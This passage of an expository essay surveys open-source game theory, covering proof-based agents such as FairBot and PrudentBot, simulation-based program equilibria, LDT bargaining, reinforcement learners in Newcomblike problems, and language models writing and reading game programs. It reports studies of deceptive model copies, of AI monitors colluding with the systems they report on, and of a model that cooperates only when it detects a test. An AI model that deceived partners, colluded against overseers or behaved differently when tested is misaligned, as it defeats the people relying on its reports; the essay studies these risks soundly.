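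Like modal UDT, this FairBot can search for proofs without limit. Andrew Critch showed that the programs still cooperate if each checks only proofs up to some large enough length, which can differ between the two. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since written out the theory of such limited searches in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

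FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets $3 where it could have had $4. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof. It cooperates only if PA proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent proves that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. These are the payoffs to the program in each row:

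| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $3 | $0 | $3 | $0 |
| DefectBot | $4 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| FairBot | $3 | $1 | $3 | $3 |
| PrudentBot | $4 | $1 | $3 | $3 |

Barasz and colleagues respond to the worry that taking advantage of CooperateBot is unkind by arguing that many things in the world are CooperateBots in this sense. A cold virus, for example, could have mutated to make you sicker and didn't, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

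Programs that search for proofs ignore spaces, comments and variable names. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA can show that two programs act alike against every opponent, then every modal agent, including FairBot and PrudentBot, treats them alike. This is not quite enough to pass the swap test. An agent that cooperates if PA is consistent and defects otherwise behaves identically to CooperateBot, but it gets nothing from FairBot, while CooperateBot gets $3. A similar agent got nothing from a predictor that searches for proofs.

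The game against PrudentBot has another problem if a policy covers only the game being played. CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but CooperateBot gets nothing and FairBot gets $3, because they would act differently against DefectBot, which neither is playing.

### Why no program does best against every opponent

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs in every column of the table. But someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except PrudentBot. PrudentBot would get at most $1 against this opponent, while DefectBot would get $4. We can build such an opponent for any program, so no program gets the best available result against all opponents.

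This opponent responds to program text, so one might hope that PrudentBot is at least the best modal agent when its opponents are modal agents too. Barasz and colleagues give two reasons why this fails:

- **Opponents can reward folly.** TrollBot cooperates if PA proves that the other program would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets $3 from it and PrudentBot gets $1. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.
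- **Opponents can be too complicated.** There is a series of FairBot-like programs whose rules involve more and more layers of assumptions about PA's consistency. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with all the programs beyond some point in the series.

Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, and they think PrudentBot may be good enough for the opponents one should expect. They leave open whether anyone could make this precise. Their doubt is about how often such opponents occur, so it supports weighting problems by probability rather than calling some of them unfair.

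### Running the other program

A program could also determine its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and makes the same move as the simulated program.

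Suppose the probability is 5%. When two copies play, each simulation has a 5% chance of cooperating, which ends the chain, and otherwise starts another simulation. The chain ends after about 19 simulations on average. Each program then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both players get $3.

Now suppose that a player submits some other program, which cooperates with probability *p*. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*p*, so the player averages

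*V*(*p*) = $3 × (0.05 + 0.95*p*) + $1 × (1 − *p*) = $1.15 + $1.85 × *p*.

Always cooperating earns $3 and always defecting earns $1.15, so the player can't gain by defecting. The formula depends on her program only through *p*, so the game passes the swap test, provided her program finishes running and acts the same in a simulation as in the real game.

With three players, the method can make simulations multiply without end. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average. A program could instead simulate one opponent at random, but this makes it hard to punish the right one. If it sees player 2 defect, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

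Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, avoid the runaway growth by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to work out which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. In the first round it acts without simulating anyone. In a later round it simulates everyone's moves in the earlier ones, so a program in the fourth round never needs simulations nested more than three deep. These programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could limit her to. Simulation without a shared list can't sustain all the sets of payoffs that comparing the programs' text can.

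| The other program | Does a harmless rewrite change the payoff? | Does the game pass the swap test? |
|---|---|---|
| compares text (CliqueBot) | yes | no |
| looks for a proof of cooperation (FairBot) | no, if PA can prove that the rewrite is harmless | only among agents whose behaviour PA can prove |
| also looks for a proof about a third program (PrudentBot) | no, if PA can prove that the rewrite is harmless | as for FairBot, and only if policies cover other games |
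| runs the player's program (Oesterheld) | no | yes, if the program acts the same when simulated |

In the interview, Oesterheld says he doesn't think depending only on behaviour is enough to make a decision problem fair, and the game against a fixed copy of Fiona is a good reason to agree.

### The rock that demands nine dollars

The forum post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a game in which two players each write down a dollar amount and receive that amount if the total is $10 or less. One player follows a logical decision theory (LDT), such as FDT, and the other is a rock with "$9" painted on it.

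The LDT agent writes 1, as the UDT agent did when a human wrote 9, and the rock "gets" $9. But the LDT agent won't give in to another reasoning agent that demands $9, or to a rock that such an agent painted in order to exploit it. If it did, everyone would demand $9. So the payoffs depend on who makes the demand:

| Player | Demand | LDT agent writes | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that nobody planned | $9 | 1 | $9 |
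| Reasoning agent | $9 | more than 1 | $0 |
| Reasoning agent | $5 | 5 | $5 |

The first two players make the same demand and get different amounts, so the game fails the swap test. A commenter on the post called the game unfair for this reason, comparing it to one that pays only alphabetizers. The post's author replied that if playing against an LDT agent is an unfair problem, LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent. Anyone who follows a decision theory can expect to meet others who follow it too.

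The post also argues that every agent loses some game of this kind. Call the agent X:

1. *X always writes 1 against the rock.* In the game against X, another copy of X can average at most $5, because the two copies are in identical positions and have $10 between them. The rock gets $9.
2. *X sometimes writes more than 1 against the rock.* In the game against the rock, X then averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it gets $1.

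In the second case, the rock treats all players alike, so a loss is due to X's policy, though that policy might earn more elsewhere. In the first case, the game fails the swap test if X gives in only to rocks. If X gives in to everyone who demands $9, the game passes, but the copy of X is still in Fiona's position because its opponent always makes the same demand it does.

The complaint of unfairness doesn't help someone who has to build an agent and send it into such games. Suppose she considers sending a simple program that always demands $9. If the LDT agent gives in only when it mistakes the program for an unplanned rock, which happens with probability *f*, the program averages *f* × $9. This beats a fair split of $5 only if *f* is more than about 56%. A commenter doubted that she could fool an LDT agent at all, and expected a rock built for this purpose to average slightly less than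 $5. The LDT agent could hold such rocks to an average of $4.95 by giving in to them 55% of the time.

The LDT agent could also treat every demand for $9 this way, wherever it came from. The game would then pass the swap test, and nobody would gain by demanding more than $5. But the agent would average only $0.55 against an unplanned rock, instead of $1. The post quotes a line from Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* that shows why this would be strange: a farmer shouldn't reject a field's "offer" because the harvest is unfairly small. So an agent may have a good reason to respond differently depending on where a demand came from, even though this makes the game unfair to the other player.

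An agent can also benefit from having readable code. In the ordinary ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Arbital describes a proposer who follows CDT or EDT and simulates an LDT responder before making an offer. The proposer finds that the responder would reject anything below $9, so it offers $9 and keeps $1. This game passes the swap test, because any responder with the same policy would get the same offer. But the policy works only if the proposer can predict it, and a responder who uses it against a proposer who can't see the code and offers $5 gets nothing.

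### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Designers train most modern AI systems rather than programming a decision theory into them. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different acts and gradually does more of what has earned rewards. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what such a learner does when its rewards depend on its policy as well as its acts (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*).

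Suppose an experimenter has a self-driving car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and finds that it does better on careful days. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, drivers cut them off. The experiment missed this effect because it compared individual days of driving, when nobody could predict how the car would behave.

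Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. Box B holds 10 if the predictor predicts one-boxing, and box A always holds 5. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner takes only box B, and predicts one-boxing with that probability.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
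| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The learners in the paper keep an estimate of what each act earns and increasingly choose the act with the higher estimate. In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner takes both boxes more and more often, even though its overall average falls as it does so. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each act the learner takes under it is the best one given that the learner has that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is always to take both boxes. The learner therefore ends up making the same choice as a follower of CDT, without having been taught CDT.

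The result depends on the predictor knowing the learner's probabilities but not its individual choices. If the predictor instead predicted each choice with some fixed accuracy, the rounds in which the learner took one box would pay more on average, and it would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI systems, because a program can choose at least pseudo-randomly, and someone with its code can work out or estimate the probabilities without knowing how each choice will turn out.

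Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus with a reward of 10 for surviving, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner can't stay at that policy because it always gives most of its probability to whichever act currently looks best. Bell and colleagues changed the rewards so that meeting Death in Aleppo still earned 5, which made the best policy going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In tens of thousands of simulated runs, another type of learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its experimenting slowly enough.

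These problems pass the swap test by definition, because the rewards depend only on the learner's acts, its policy and chance. Letting the predictor look at the learner's code doesn't make it unfair that the learner gets 5 instead of 10. Its designers have a reason to improve it, and Bell and colleagues hoped their results would help people detect and correct such failures.

Later work widened the range of environments and tried other learners. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that can depend on what the agent would do after any imaginable history. One of them trains its own copy of the agent on the real history with every reward changed to zero, to show how the agent would have acted if it had never received a reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*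 applies the worst-case method described earlier and argues that neither CDT nor EDT correctly captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Until recently, people wrote the programs in program games by hand, but language models can now read and write them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such programs. They showed each model the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one at a time, and asked whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They then ran the strategies to check the answers.

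To see whether the models relied on helpful names such as "Tit for Tat", Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This doesn't change what a program does. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | Original names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 81.7% |
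| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B), reasoning step by step | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B), answering directly | 68.5% | 49.8% |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that renaming has only a minor effect, which is true of the best models. But even a small effect means two programs with the same policy can be treated differently. Suppose an agent cooperates only with programs that o4-mini judges to be cooperative, and that o4-mini misjudges cooperative and uncooperative programs equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a program that cooperates would average $2.63 with its original names and $2.53 with meaningless ones. If Qwen 2.5 Coder did the judging without step-by-step reasoning, the averages would be about $2.06 and $1.49. The game fails the swap test in both cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well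 narrow the gap.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, each copy wrote a program to play ten rounds, and from the second stage on it could first read its opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies just to maximize their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They used two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can hurt each other by picking up coins of the other player's colour.

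The deceptive copies didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the results to simulate how a mixed population would change if the more successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest copies was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the copies that simply maximized their own payoff always took over.

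The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that they relied more on their opponents' past moves, as Tit for Tat does. A program that responds only to moves can't treat two opponents differently because of how their code looks. But the model that wrote the program had usually read the opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classified only 9.9% of the programs after the first stage as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. So an opponent's code in one stage could still affect the payoffs in the next.

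*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies, because exact program equilibrium is very hard to achieve in practice.

### Knowing only part of the other program

Agents that meet in practice will often know much less about each other than their code and weights would reveal. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent may be able to question a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the model's output. Or it may know only that the other agent comes from the same company or model family. In their version of the program game, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. This is the ordinary program game if the distribution always identifies the opponent exactly, and the original prisoner's dilemma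 if the distribution is the same whoever the opponent is.

Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments with the prisoner's dilemma that giving programs more information about each other made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs multiplied. They regard this partly as a danger. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, "cooperation" between them is collusion against the people relying on the report. They therefore suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other.

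Partial information also makes unfair treatment more likely. Suppose an agent can see only which family its opponent belongs to. It knows that 90% of family A's members cooperate but only 20% of family B's do, so it cooperates with A and defects against B. A member of A that cooperates gets $3, while a member of B with the same policy gets nothing. Like the predictor that goes by nationality, this agent judges its opponent by group, so the cooperative member of B can't improve its result by cooperating more reliably. It could get $1 by defecting, as most of its family does.

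### What inspecting weights can establish

Checking whether two models have identical weights is easy, but the test has the same weakness as CliqueBot, because a little further training changes the weights even if it doesn't affect any choice that matters.

It is harder to prove things about trained models than about hand-written programs. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. In the interview, Oesterheld also questions which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Filan suggests that the proofs in these theoretical models stand in for well-founded beliefs that fall short of proof, but neither he nor Oesterheld claims to know whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for such beliefs.

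Bell and colleagues observe that anyone who can run an agent's code can estimate its action probabilities by sampling, even if nobody can extract the exact values from the code. For example, if a model cooperates in all of 1,000 independent runs on the same input, we can be 95% confident that it would defect less than 0.3% of the time on that input. That bound may not hold for a different input, and a real opponent might phrase its offer differently or mention something the test left out.

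The estimate also assumes that the model can't distinguish the test from the real choice. A model that cooperates only when it recognizes a test would pass all 1,000 runs, and a partner who relied on those results would get nothing while the model got $4. Cooper and colleagues' programs avoid this by construction, because a simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after its own and so can't detect that it is in a simulation. To achieve something similar, an inspector would have to give the model everything it would see in the real case.

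A model's owner could instead let the model write a short program and publish that program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that people can read and test such a program, and sometimes formally verify it, which they can't do with a model's weights. They did no formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models can be formally verified. The published program is informative only if it makes the choice. If the model can override or replace it before the deal is complete, the other side still has to predict the model.

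These methods also differ in how fairly they treat the model. An inspector who samples a model's choices will treat two models with the same policy alike, apart from luck in the sampling. An inspector who searches the weights for a feature that usually accompanies defection may treat them differently if only one has it. If 5% of cooperative models have the feature, a partner who refuses to deal with any model that has it will turn away that 5%, even though they would have cooperated.
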